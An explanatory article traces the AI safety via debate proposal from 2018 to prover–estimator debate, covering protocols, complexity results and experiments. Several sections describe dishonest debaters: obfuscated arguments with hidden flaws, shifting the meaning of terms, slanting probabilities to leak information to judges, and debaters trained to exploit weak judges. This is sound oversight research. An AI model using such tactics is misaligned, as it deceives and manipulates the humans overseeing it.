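# AI safety via debate: how Geoffrey Irving and his colleagues revised the proposal, from 2018 to prover–estimator debate

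## What did the 2018 proposal claim, and what did it assume about the debaters?

AI safety via debate is a proposal for training AI systems to answer truthfully when no human can check the answer directly. Two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, the judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (May 2018), when all three worked at OpenAI. Researchers classify it as scalable oversight, meaning methods for giving AI systems accurate training feedback on tasks that humans cannot judge unaided.

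Ordinary training on human feedback works as long as a person can recognise a good result. For example, people can train a simulated robot to do a backflip because they can see whether it did one, even though they couldn't control its joints by hand. The method fails when the rater cannot tell good results from bad ones. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a legal contract, in which a misplaced comma can cost a company millions, but expert readers are too expensive to check every line of every draft during training. If the rater misses the flaw, training rewards the flawed contract. A second AI could point out flaws, but its objections may also be wrong, and the rater may be no better at judging those. In debate, the AIs continue exchanging objections and replies until they reach something the rater can check.

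Geoffrey Irving, the first author, has worked on debate under several employers. He writes in *Why I joined AISI* that he led the Reflection Team at OpenAI and the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind before joining the British government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). He became its chief scientist, then left in 2026 to co-found Resolution, a nonprofit that researches the alignment of superintelligent AI.

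### The protocol

A debate protocol is the set of rules for who says what in such an argument, what the judge checks, and how each side earns its reward. The 2018 version has five steps.

1. Both debaters, conventionally Alice and Bob, receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
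5. The reward is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains the other loses.

The judge can simply be told to pick the debater who said the most useful true thing. The debate is zero-sum because, if the judge could reward both debaters for seeming honest, the two could settle on consistent lies and neither would have a reason to expose the other.

Training works by self-play, the method that produced superhuman Go programs. One network plays both sides over many debates, so Bob improves as fast as Alice. Human time is scarce, so the authors suggested training another model to predict the human judge's verdicts and using it to judge most of the debates. After training, the developers can skip the debate and take the system's opening answer.

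The proposal depends on what Irving and colleagues called their central claim, that in this game it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". They presented this as an empirical claim that could hold in some settings and fail in others. Where it holds, a debater does best by telling the truth as convincingly as possible, because an opponent will exploit anything else. They also hoped that ordinary training methods would find this honest strategy and produce systems about as capable as those trained with no safety measures.

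The proposal's everyday example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side no longer expects to change the judge's mind. The debaters follow a single line of argument instead of listing all the merits of Alaska and Bali. Each makes the strongest move available, and a debater who abandons the line ("wait, no, Hawaii!") loses. The full case for an answer is a huge tree of points and counterpoints. The idea is that one path through the tree, picked by two strong opponents, is evidence about the whole tree.

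### How a weak judge can settle a hard question

The authors also describe a debate about a counting problem, which reaches a fact the judge can verify, as the vacation debate never quite does. The problem is easy to work through with small numbers. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below 16. The true answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says seven. The judge can add, and can test one number for primality, but has no time to go through the whole range. The rules require Alice to split her count between the two halves of the range, and Bob to pick the half he disputes.

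| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How Alice splits it | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 14 is not prime, 15 is | 15 |

The judge checks 15, finds that it is 3 × 5, and awards the debate to Bob. Alice could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but her counts for the two halves have to add up to seven, so at least one is always wrong. If she had said six and split the count honestly, Bob would have had no false count to challenge. Sixteen numbers take four rounds, and a billion take about thirty. In a recursive debate like this one, the debaters split a claim into subclaims, choose one, and repeat the process until the judge can check what is left.

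To find out how far this goes, Irving and his colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program and used complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. They let the judge be any polynomial-time program, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as the square or the cube. Theorists treat polynomial time as the rough boundary of what is practical.

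- With no debaters, the judge can answer the questions in the class called P, those it can work out alone.
- With one statement from one debater, the judge can answer the questions in NP. These have answers that may be hard to find but are easy to check, like a completed sudoku.
- With a statement from Alice and a reply from Bob, the judge can settle questions of the form "is there an opening that no reply defeats?", which is a step further up.
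- If the number of alternating statements may itself grow polynomially with the question, and both sides play perfectly, the judge can decide everything in PSPACE. That class contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

PSPACE is a very large class that includes perfect play in board games with a limited number of moves, and simulations that run for exponentially many steps. The halving trick lets a quick judge settle such problems. A computation with modest memory may run for a trillion steps, but each snapshot of its memory is short. Alice states the final snapshot and the one halfway through. Bob says which half contains an error. Alice gives the snapshot in the middle of that half, Bob chooses again, and after forty halvings they disagree about a single step, which the judge runs.

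The mathematics partly predated the 2018 proposal. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) traces the study of such arguments between all-powerful provers back to work by Chandra and others in 1981. The 2018 proposal's contribution was to treat the game as a way of training AI. Irving and his colleagues offered the PSPACE theorem as an analogy. They took it as a sign that the judge's weakness need not be what limits the system, though they did not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

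In *Debate is efficient with your time* (February 2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues asked how much of a debate the judge has to read. In their protocol, Alice writes out every intermediate value of a computation expressed as a circuit of simple logic gates, and Bob names one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads only Bob's pointer, the gate's output and its two inputs. Pointing to one gate among *s* takes log₂ *s* bits, so the judge reads log₂ *s* + 3 bits, or about 43 for a circuit of a trillion gates. For harder problems, the two sides first hold an ordinary debate, and Alice then writes out the judge's checking procedure in the same way.

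The resulting theorem is that for any problem a polynomial-time judge can settle by debate, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to log *n*, where *n* is the length of the input. If the answer depends on the whole input, no protocol can use fewer than log₂ *n* bits. The authors give the example of about 20 bits for a million-bit input. That is log₂ of a million, and a real problem could need a few times more, depending on how elaborate the judge's checking procedure is. The debaters still have to produce the whole transcript, which can be vastly longer than the part the judge reads.

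### Debaters without limits

In the halving game, Alice has to know the correct snapshot at step 500 billion, and Bob has to know it too, or he cannot tell which half is wrong. In effect, both must have run the whole computation, which no physical machine could do for the exponentially long computations in PSPACE. The 2018 theorem assumes that both have unlimited computing power. Irving and his colleagues said so in their conclusion, where they also noted that their model judge never makes mistakes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in the prover–estimator paper, call the assumption about the debaters "too-strong". The query-counting paper keeps this assumption, and its open problems include debaters with limited computing power and whether debates between real language models behave as the theory predicts.

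The halving game also requires every step to have exactly one correct outcome. If the steps involve chance, as in a simulated weather system, Alice can choose a possible outcome that suits her at each one. Bob then has no single step to object to, even though the final result is very improbable. Irving and colleagues knew of this problem but did not solve it.

The theorem describes debaters who play perfectly in a deterministic world. It doesn't establish what happens when the debaters have limited abilities and a lie is hard to find.

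### The MNIST experiment

For the 2018 paper, Irving and his colleagues ran one machine experiment, on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. They wanted debaters with an advantage over the judge, but the AI of the time was weaker than people at most tasks, so they gave the debaters more information instead of more intelligence. The debaters saw the whole image, while the judge, a small neural network, saw only a few pixels. They had trained the judge beforehand to guess the digit from six pixels (four in another version) picked at random from the pen strokes.

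One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing one pixel at a time, and could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them. The judge then picked whichever of the two digits its network scored higher. A search program with full access to the judge played the debaters, which were not trained, and chose each pixel after 10,000 trial continuations. In another version, the liar did not have to name a digit in advance and won if the judge picked any wrong one.

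| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Accuracy with debate, lie left open | Accuracy with debate, lie fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

Debate helped in every version of the experiment, and helped far more when the liar had to commit to one false digit. The honest player then had to refute only one false claim, which fits the theory that short debates work by reducing the number of arguments in play. Although the judge chose between only two digits in that version, guessing would not have been right half the time, because the liar could try all nine false digits and won if any succeeded. Most successful lies involved an 8 or a 9. Irving and his colleagues suspected this was an artefact of the rules, since the honest player could not reveal a blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

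This is thin evidence for the central claim, because it comes from a 2018 toy test with a machine judge, and the debaters revealed pixels, which could not be false in the way sentences can. Irving and his colleagues also played an informal game in which human debaters told a human judge whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal one pixel. They found lying extremely difficult. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, adds that the players usually had to limit how fast the judge could ask for information to give the liar a fair chance.

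Tests with language models came later, and the results are mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people in all, on unfamiliar scientific topics. They arranged the questions so that roughly half of the judges started with the wrong general belief. Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still not far above chance when there are two options. Hearing from a single AI adviser did not raise it. Weaker AI judges mostly did not improve comparably, and some got worse.

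Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested AI judges on code and logic puzzles and found that debate helped in three of five pairings of models. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's points. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. This fits poorly with the 2018 theory, in which debate gets its power from long exchanges, although they did not test whether rebuttals help during training. Neither team trained its debaters. Others have, and Carro and colleagues report that reinforcement learning with a weaker AI judge has improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught debaters to exploit the judge.

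### What worried the authors

A good part of the 2018 paper lists ways the idea could fail, many of which concern the judge. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. A debate follows only one path, so Bob's refutation may depend on a premise that both debaters accept and the judge does not. Irving and his colleagues thought a judge above some threshold of competence would be good enough, but did not know whether humans meet it. They suggested a majority vote among several judges, or giving more weight to people who prove better at judging.

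They also worried about whether judges could follow an expert dispute. Their example is a proof thousands of pages long. Alice names the lemma where she says the first mistake occurs, and the debate narrows to one inference about "functors" and "adjoints", words the judge has never seen. In principle, the judge can still check that the conclusion follows from statements both sides accept. They expected readers to find this unsettling, and asked whether one debater might slip in a step that looks logical but isn't. Some questions also require weighing many weak pieces of evidence together, and a debate about one piece at a time may handle these badly. If a question is too hard, they wanted the winning move to be an admission of ignorance that the debater can defend, since they found honest ignorance acceptable but thought "successful lies could be disastrous".

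Irving and his colleagues recognized that no trained system debates perfectly. They hoped that nearly perfect debaters would be nearly honest, but admitted that this was far from a solid argument. Training might also cycle. Both debaters could learn to be honest and, for lack of practice, forget how to expose lies. One could then start lying again and win for a while. The debaters also have to be evenly matched, because a much stronger one could tell lies that the other cannot refute.

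Self-play solves the last problem by giving both sides the same network. It does not help when two equally matched debaters both suspect an argument is wrong but cannot find the flaw. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported this failure in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem.

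## Which flaw did tests with human debaters expose, and what did the 2023 protocol do about it?

In 2019 language models were too weak to debate hard questions, so a team at OpenAI, with Irving as one of its main researchers, tested the idea on people. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues reported on the first six months of this work. The team reasoned that if it could find rules that keep human experts honest in front of a layperson, similar rules might work for training models.

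In each test, two debaters who understood a physics problem argued before a judge who did not. One honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The problems, from the book *Thinking Physics*, need little mathematics but are easy to get wrong. One problem is whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with a big air pocket inside it melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes of reading.

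Free-form debate did not work reliably, even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on it. The team then gave up statistical comparisons and looked for flaws in its own rules. It ran debates, studied how the dishonest debater succeeded, changed the rules and ran more. This produced a catalogue of tricks rather than a measured success rate. *Debate update*, published by Barnes and Christiano in December 2020, lists the main tricks and their repairs.

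| What the dishonest debater did | Repair |
|---|---|
| Dodged questions, or pretended not to understand them | Debaters state separate claims, each round narrows to one of them, and the winner of the last round wins the debate |
| Made true claims that together gave a misleading picture | Either side can turn the debate to which answer the claims really support |
| Returned to the same question again and again, so that the debate never ended | A debater pays a few points to choose the next claim |
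| Said 99.99% where the honest figure was 98%, and so looked better 98% of the time | Points reward accurate probabilities instead of wins |
| Changed the meaning of a term halfway through | Cross-examination |

The charge for choosing a claim is small, and a debater who knows where the real mistake is can expect to win it back.

### Cross-examination

In one debate about an iceberg with an air bubble, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so water spills over. This argument uses "the iceberg" in two senses. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill over. An increase in the displacement of the ice and air together would make it spill over, but no such increase happens. The dishonest debater used whichever meaning suited the part under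 attack. The honest debater had 250 characters to explain this to a judge who was mostly looking at one small part of the argument.

Developers can save a copy of an AI debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy has no record of which part of the argument is now under attack, so it can't pick the convenient meaning. The honest debater asks it several times. If the copy always answers "only the ice", the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If its answers vary, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

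Barnes had first wanted debaters to write down in advance every claim they might need, but there were far too many possible lines of argument. Questioning a saved copy of a debater has much the same effect. People can't be copied, so the human debaters agreed to go back and replay the debate whenever an answer came as a surprise. In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long, though the proof still assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

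### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Cross-examination forces a liar to commit to one argument, but this only helps if the honest debater can find the mistake in it. Barnes had trouble doing so when she played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that without friction the distances had to be equal, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also use Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of a fluid to its pressure, to argue that water squirts further from one pipe. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but she couldn't find the mistake.

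By December 2020, this had become the main finding. Barnes and Christiano call a false argument of this kind an obfuscated argument. Irving commented on drafts of their report but did not co-write it.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. A computer can quickly establish that the number is composite (not prime) without finding its factors. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the possible factors into a million intervals and claims, for each interval, that it contains no factor. At most two of these claims are false. Bob knows from the quick test that at least one is, but neither he nor Alice knows which. If he challenges one at random, his chance of picking a false one is at most two in a million. The intervals are still far too large to search, so the debaters keep splitting the one he chose, and the judge ends up checking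 a claim that is almost certainly true. If Bob could reliably tell which interval to challenge, he could factor the number, and much encryption depends on nobody being able to do that.

Bob's own argument is a proof that the quick test never calls a prime number composite. The proof is correct, but it has many steps, so Alice can say about it what Bob says about her argument, that it contains a mistake she can't find. Every step the judge checks in Bob's proof will be right, but so will almost every step in Alice's argument. To tell them apart, the judge would have to check enough steps to catch a very rare error, and debate was supposed to save the judge that work.

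Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to defeat debate, because Bob could probably convince the judge that a mistake in a short proof is much easier to find than the factors of a 617-digit number. They were more worried about arguments that look ordinary, and they gave a general recipe for making them. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that has about a 50% chance of being true. She asserts that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these assertions is false, but nobody knows which. She can split each of them in the same way, and after twenty rounds her case rests on about a million statements, only one of which is false.

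As far as they could tell, they could build arguments like this for every physics question they were studying. Honest arguments looked similar. In two honest examples, less than half of the argument already contained around 30 claims. The debaters' biggest disagreement about any final claim was between roughly 100% and 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater. They thought this was probably unreasonable to ask. An expert may have a much shorter reason for believing the answer, but that reason often rests on experience and intuition, which a layperson can't check.

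Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that perfect play might be too hard to compute. The new observation was that a dishonest debater could often create this difficulty on purpose, in ordinary language. Barnes and Christiano had no fix. They concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA, rather than PSPACE as had been hoped in 2018. Conclusions in MA have a proof short enough to write out in full, which a fast checker that may use randomness can verify.

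### How researchers received it

One reader of the report asked whether the problem was specific to physics, and whether anyone had shown the flawed arguments to other experts. The authors had not done so systematically. The reader also suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the opponent's argument was of this suspicious kind. The authors agreed that this was the obvious next step, but feared that an expert's suspicion would often come from having solved many similar problems, experience that is hard to turn into an argument.

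The flaw also affects iterated amplification, a related proposal by Christiano. In amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into subquestions for an AI, a new AI learns to imitate the result, and the process repeats. If someone splits a question into subquestions that the AI can't answer, the final answer may be wrong, and nobody can tell a bad split from a good one without working through the whole tree of subquestions. Rohin Shah, who worked at DeepMind, agreed in *Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate* (2021) that amplification had the same problem. He was unsure whether it would matter in practice and thought that general techniques for making AI robust might deal with it, but described himself as very confused about how.

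Barnes was more pessimistic. In April 2021, after she had stopped working on debate, she told Daniel Filan on his podcast AXRP that the team had not robustly shown by experiment that debaters could do this. They had made up several such arguments, looked them over and judged that a debater could get good at it with practice. She didn't think others had to believe it on that basis, but she thought the problem made debate "significantly less powerful than we were hoping" and that changing the rules would not fix it.

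Another reader had proposed a simple way around the problem. Both debaters write out their whole argument in terms the judge can understand, then each may quote and challenge any passage from the other's. The authors replied that this is close to how they would run debate in practice, but that it works only for arguments short enough to write down. Three years later, Irving and two colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a theorem about a very similar protocol.

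### Human judgement as an oracle

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published doubly-efficient debate in November 2023 and presented it at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2024. The protocol is called doubly efficient because the judge does very little work and the honest debater does only slightly more than it takes to solve the problem, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power.

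The 2023 protocol represents human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers small questions. The task is a list of instructions in plain language, some of which call for a human opinion. The debaters may consult the oracle as often as they like, because in practice they predict what a person would say. When the judge consults it, a real person has to answer, so the theorem counts only the judge's questions as human effort.

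The black box also explains why there are two debaters. In 1992, Adi Shamir proved that a single untrusted prover can convince a fast checker of any true statement in PSPACE, if the checker can ask questions. Other theorists found ways to encode a proof so that a checker has a fair chance of catching an error after reading three bits chosen at random. These methods need an exact mathematical description of the computation, and nobody has one for human judgement. Theorists showed in the 1990s that the general theorems are false when the computation can consult a black box. Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem by adding an opponent who looks for the error. A second debater may not always be necessary, though, since *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops efficient single-prover protocols for computations that consult an oracle.

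### The protocol and its costs

The basic version has three steps.

1. Alice writes out the whole computation, including her prediction of every human answer it calls for.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and to the earlier entries it depends on.
3. The judge reads only those entries and checks the step, asking a person at most one question. If the step is right, Alice wins. Otherwise Bob does.

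If Alice's final answer is false, at least one step doesn't follow from the entries before it, and Bob can find that step by doing the computation himself. If her answer is true and she has written out the computation correctly, he has no error to find. The protocol therefore guarantees that an honest debater defending a true claim can win (completeness) and that a debater defending a false claim gains nothing against an honest opponent (soundness).

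For a computation of *T* steps with oracle questions of length *l*, each honest debater needs time proportional to *T* log *T*, and the judge needs time proportional to *l* log *T*. The number of human answers doesn't grow with *T*. With a million steps, log₂ *T* is about 20, so, ignoring constant factors, each honest debater does roughly 20 million units of work and the judge does about 20 for each character of the question.

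Obfuscated arguments fail here because Alice has to write out every step in a form that a person can check. The claim "There is no factor in this interval" doesn't meet that requirement, so she would have to write out the search of the interval, which she can't do.

People also disagree with each other, so a second version lets the oracle's answers vary randomly. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn, and the instructions say to leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw. Alice says that three quarters of people would call a particular study clearly flawed. If Bob disputes her figure, the judge asks human raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters. If Bob accepts it, each debater supplies a random number, and the two numbers together decide whether the study is left out. The 2018 framework assumed deterministic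 systems, and this version extends debate to systems that involve chance.

Small errors in Alice's probabilities can add up over a long computation. The theorem therefore assumes that if every probability the oracle uses shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than *K* points. The number of human answers needed grows with *K*², so the protocol meaningfully reduces that number only if *K* is well below the square root of *T*. An honest debater defending a true claim wins at least 60% of the time and a liar wins at most 40%, and repeating the debate widens the gap.

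The number of human answers the protocol needs is constant only in the sense that it doesn't grow with the length of the task. With *K* = 1, the published formula has the judge collect about 20 million human answers to settle one disputed step. The authors chose their numbers to make the proof work, and nobody would run the protocol that way.

### Correct verdicts that leak information

The tolerance for small errors also lets Alice, in the version with random answers, win honestly on the question being debated while using her choice of probabilities to convey something else, as Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) showed in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. In their example, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice establishes that it is, but slants the evidence to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage, though nobody had asked about the cause.

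She does this by shifting each probability slightly in one direction. If every shift is small enough, Bob has no single step to challenge and her chance of winning hardly changes. The amount of information leaked grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds times the square of the shift, until a fixed share of the total has leaked. A shift one tenth the size therefore needs a hundred times as many rounds to leak the same amount, and this protocol has a round for every step of the computation.

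As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob challenge the average error over a window of recent rounds. Over 100 rounds, this can expose a steady bias about a tenth the size of the smallest one that checking a single round could expose. But the judge then has to examine the whole window, so the protocol saves less human effort. The 2023 theorem is unaffected because it is about correct verdicts, but an AI trained this way could still influence its judges on matters outside the debate.

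### Arguments too long to write out

The main drawback of the 2023 protocol is that Alice must first write out the entire argument in steps that a person could check, and for many questions that argument may be far too long. For example, an AI may answer quickly because it has learned a good rule of thumb from its training data, but to justify the rule to a person, it might have to go through something as large as the training data itself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list this as an open problem. They also ask what happens if human judgement is wrong on some questions, or if the debaters can predict it only roughly.

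A follow-up from the same project, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (June 2024), explains why the factoring trick also defeats the obvious remedy, in which Alice writes a short argument in large steps that only an AI can check, then expands only the step Bob picks into smaller ones. If the short argument has a thousand steps and each expands into a thousand more, she writes 2,000 steps instead of a million. But Alice can fill the short argument with statements that neither AI can check, such as "no factor in this interval", so Bob again doesn't know which one to pick.

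The follow-up proposes that Bob could expose the bluff with a problem whose answer he secretly knows. He multiplies two primes he has chosen and asks a fresh copy of Alice which intervals contain a factor. If she claims to know, he can show that she's wrong. This works for factoring, but for some problems, including certain puzzles built from cryptographic hash functions, Bob can't practically make a convincing example whose answer he knows. A reader asked why Alice wouldn't just say "I don't know" to the new problem. The researchers replied that this would count against her only if the two problems were known to be about equally hard, and that they could not yet state that condition in a useful way. They added that they had a different protocol with better properties. Prover–estimator debate followed in June 2025.

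## How does prover–estimator debate work, and what does it prove?

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed prover–estimator debate so that Bob only has to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true, and no longer has to find the flaw in an obfuscated argument. If he suspects a mistake but doesn't know where it is, he can spread his doubt evenly across the subclaims. This puts him at a disadvantage only if Alice knows better than he does which subclaims are more likely to be false.

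Brown-Cohen and Irving compare the situation to a code review in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). A programmer submits a change that puts all the logic for a task into one giant Python function. The reviewer is fairly sure that it contains bugs but can't say where, and the programmer probably can't either. A reviewer who has to name the faulty line will often fail, even though the suspicion is justified.

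### One round

Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. Before the first round, Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. A random draw comes up yes with that probability and no otherwise, and Alice earns a small opening reward if it matches her answer. Each round has four steps.

1. Alice splits the current claim into subclaims. A rule fixed in advance turns their truth values into a verdict on the claim, such as "true if most of the subclaims are true".
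2. Bob gives each subclaim a probability. He can also link them, for example by saying that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the one.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too low, too high or about right.
4. That subclaim becomes the current claim, and the next round begins.

After the last split, the judge decides whether the subclaim Alice picked is true. In the paper's version of the protocol, this is the only ruling a human makes.

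Alice's reward in each round is

*r*ᵏ × *a* × (outcome − *p*)

Here *p* is the probability Bob gave the current claim when it was a subclaim, and *a* is +1 if Alice calls *p* too low, −1 if she calls it too high and 0 if she calls it about right. The outcome is 1 if the claim is judged true and 0 if it is judged false. In the last round, the judge decides the outcome. In earlier rounds, a computer draws truth values for the new subclaims from Bob's probabilities and applies the combining rule, so the reward depends on whether Bob's new numbers agree with his old one. Bob's reward is the negative of Alice's. Later rounds count for more because *r* is below 1 and *k* counts down to 0.

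Suppose Bob gave a 30% probability to the claim that a drug works, and Alice says this is too low. She splits the claim into three clinical trials, any two of which would be enough to establish it, and Bob gives each an independent 90% chance of being sound. The chance that at least two are sound is then 97.2%, so Alice can expect to earn 0.672 × *r*ᵏ. Bob could have avoided this loss by giving each trial about 36%, which keeps the claim near 30%. But if the trials are sound, his estimates for all three are far too low, and Alice can pursue one of them until the judge rules.

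### A flaw that neither side can find

In the case where earlier protocols failed, Alice defends a false claim with, say, 100 subclaims that must all be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater can tell which. Both know that the main claim is false, as with the 617-digit number, so Bob gives it a 0% chance of being true. He then gives each subclaim a 1% chance of being the false one. These estimates are consistent with his 0% for the main claim, because he is still certain that one of the 100 is false, so Alice earns nothing from the comparison.

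She now has to pick a subclaim, which Bob has given a 99% chance of being true. If she says that this is too low and the judge rules at once, she has a 99% chance of gaining 0.01 and a 1% chance of losing 0.99, so on average she gains nothing. Saying "too high" reverses the signs but gives the same average. If she splits the subclaim into another 100, Bob spreads his 1% of doubt over them and gives each a 0.01% chance of being false. Under the older rules, where Bob had to choose which subclaim to challenge, he would have missed the flaw 99 times in 100 after a single split.

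Alice may know a little more than this. If she suspects, for example, that the mistake is among the more technical subclaims, Bob has to put more of his doubt there. The soundness proof shows that, whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob of limited size can choose probabilities so that her strategy gives her almost no way to tell answers drawn from them apart from the correct answers.

The proof constructs this Bob by online gradient descent, a standard method that improves a set of numbers through repeated small corrections. Bob starts by giving every combination of true and false subclaims the same probability. If some test based on Alice's strategy can tell his probabilities from the truth by a margin of at least δ, he shifts them in the direction the test reveals, and the search repeats. With *q* subclaims there are 2^*q* combinations, and a known bound on the method limits the corrections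 to a constant times 2^*q*/δ². When no such test is left, Alice's guesses about the direction of Bob's errors earn her almost nothing on average.

Nobody could run this procedure, because each correction requires the correct answers, which may take exponential computing power to find. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists, and training would have to find him another way.

In the proof, Bob can also consult Alice's strategy at every step of his calculation. In practice, both debaters should therefore be the same model or similar ones. In the comments on his post with Brown-Cohen, Irving wrote that a much stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob couldn't defend against.

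### Why an honest Alice needs a stable argument

Bob can also use this defence when he is lying. Suppose Alice's claim is true and rests on 100 true subclaims, all necessary. Bob gives the claim 0% and each subclaim 99%, and insists that exactly one is false. The honest Bob gave the same numbers above, and they are just as consistent here. Bob is completely wrong about the main claim but only one percentage point off on each subclaim, so Alice has little to expose.

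Completeness therefore requires stability, which means that small errors in the subclaims' probabilities change the conclusion's probability only slightly. In the 2025 version, an argument is (ε, ρ)-stable if errors smaller than ε in the subclaims' probabilities shift the conclusion's probability by less than ρ × ε. With ε = 0.1 and ρ = 1/2, errors of less than ten percentage points in the subclaims shift the conclusion by less than five. If Bob gives more than 90% to every subclaim of a true claim, he must give more than 95% to the claim itself.

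That version sets *r* = ε(1 − ρ)/4, which is 0.0125 for these values, so each round counts 80 times as much as the one before. Suppose Bob is at least ten points off on a true claim. As long as he stays at least ten points off on some subclaim, Alice pursues that subclaim. If he comes within ten points on all of them, his new numbers put the current claim within five points of the truth, while his old number was at least ten points off, so Alice gains from a gap of at least five points. If he never comes that close, the judge's ruling exposes an even larger error. All the earlier rounds together count for only about 1/79 as much as the current one, so even if an honest Alice lost every one of them, her losses would equal at most 1.3 points in the current round and she would still come out ahead.

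A later version of the paper no longer requires errors to shrink on their way up to the conclusion. They may grow by up to a factor of ρ, which can now be larger than 1, and the reward ratio becomes *r* = 1/ρ. Suppose a claim is true if most of nine studies support it, and six do. To deny the claim, Bob has to say that at least two of the six are unsound. If he picks two at random, he doubts each of the six with probability 1/3. An error of 1/3 on each study is enough to reverse the conclusion completely, so ρ is 3. For a large literature in which two thirds of the studies are favourable, ρ is 4. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that ρ is *n* when a claim needs all of its *n* subclaims to be true.

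With the new ratio, the stakes rise exactly as fast as Bob can shrink his error from one stage to the next. The table assumes three splits, ρ = 3, and a Bob who gives a true claim a probability of 0%. It shows the smallest error he can still have at each stage and how much he loses by returning to the truth there.

| Stage | Stake | Smallest remaining error | Cost of returning to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
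| First split | 1/27 | 1 | 1/27 |
| Second split | 1/9 | 1/3 | 1/27 |
| Third split | 1/3 | 1/9 | 1/27 |
| Judge's ruling | 1 | 1/27 | 1/27 |

By lying, Bob deprives Alice of her opening reward of 1/81 but later loses at least 1/27, so he does best by telling the truth from the start. If all nine subclaims had to be true and the stakes stayed the same, he could divide his error by nine at each split, leaving an error of 1/729 when the judge ruled. He would then lose 1/729 to save 1/81, so lying would benefit him. The developers could fix this by setting *r* to 1/9, but an honest Alice would then earn only 1/6,561 per debate. Debate would then have no advantage over checking one of the 729 bottom claims at random.

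The soundness proof doesn't assume stability, so a dishonest Alice gains nothing by making an unstable argument. Brown-Cohen and Irving describe the assumption as "required for usefulness, but not for safety". An honest Alice may know the right answer but have no stable argument for it, and then the protocol fails to reward her.

### Stability from independent evidence

Brown-Cohen and his co-authors also proved that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent evidence supports the claims at the bottom. They adapted John von Neumann's method for building reliable machines out of unreliable parts. Alice replaces each single fact the argument relies on with a majority vote among several versions of that fact, each resting on separate evidence. If 11 independent pieces of evidence are each wrong 15% of the time, the majority is wrong only about 0.3% of the time, so moderate errors in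 the individual probabilities matter little.

This calculation holds only if the 11 are independent. If they all come from the same faulty dataset, they are all wrong at the same time, so the vote is wrong 15% of the time.

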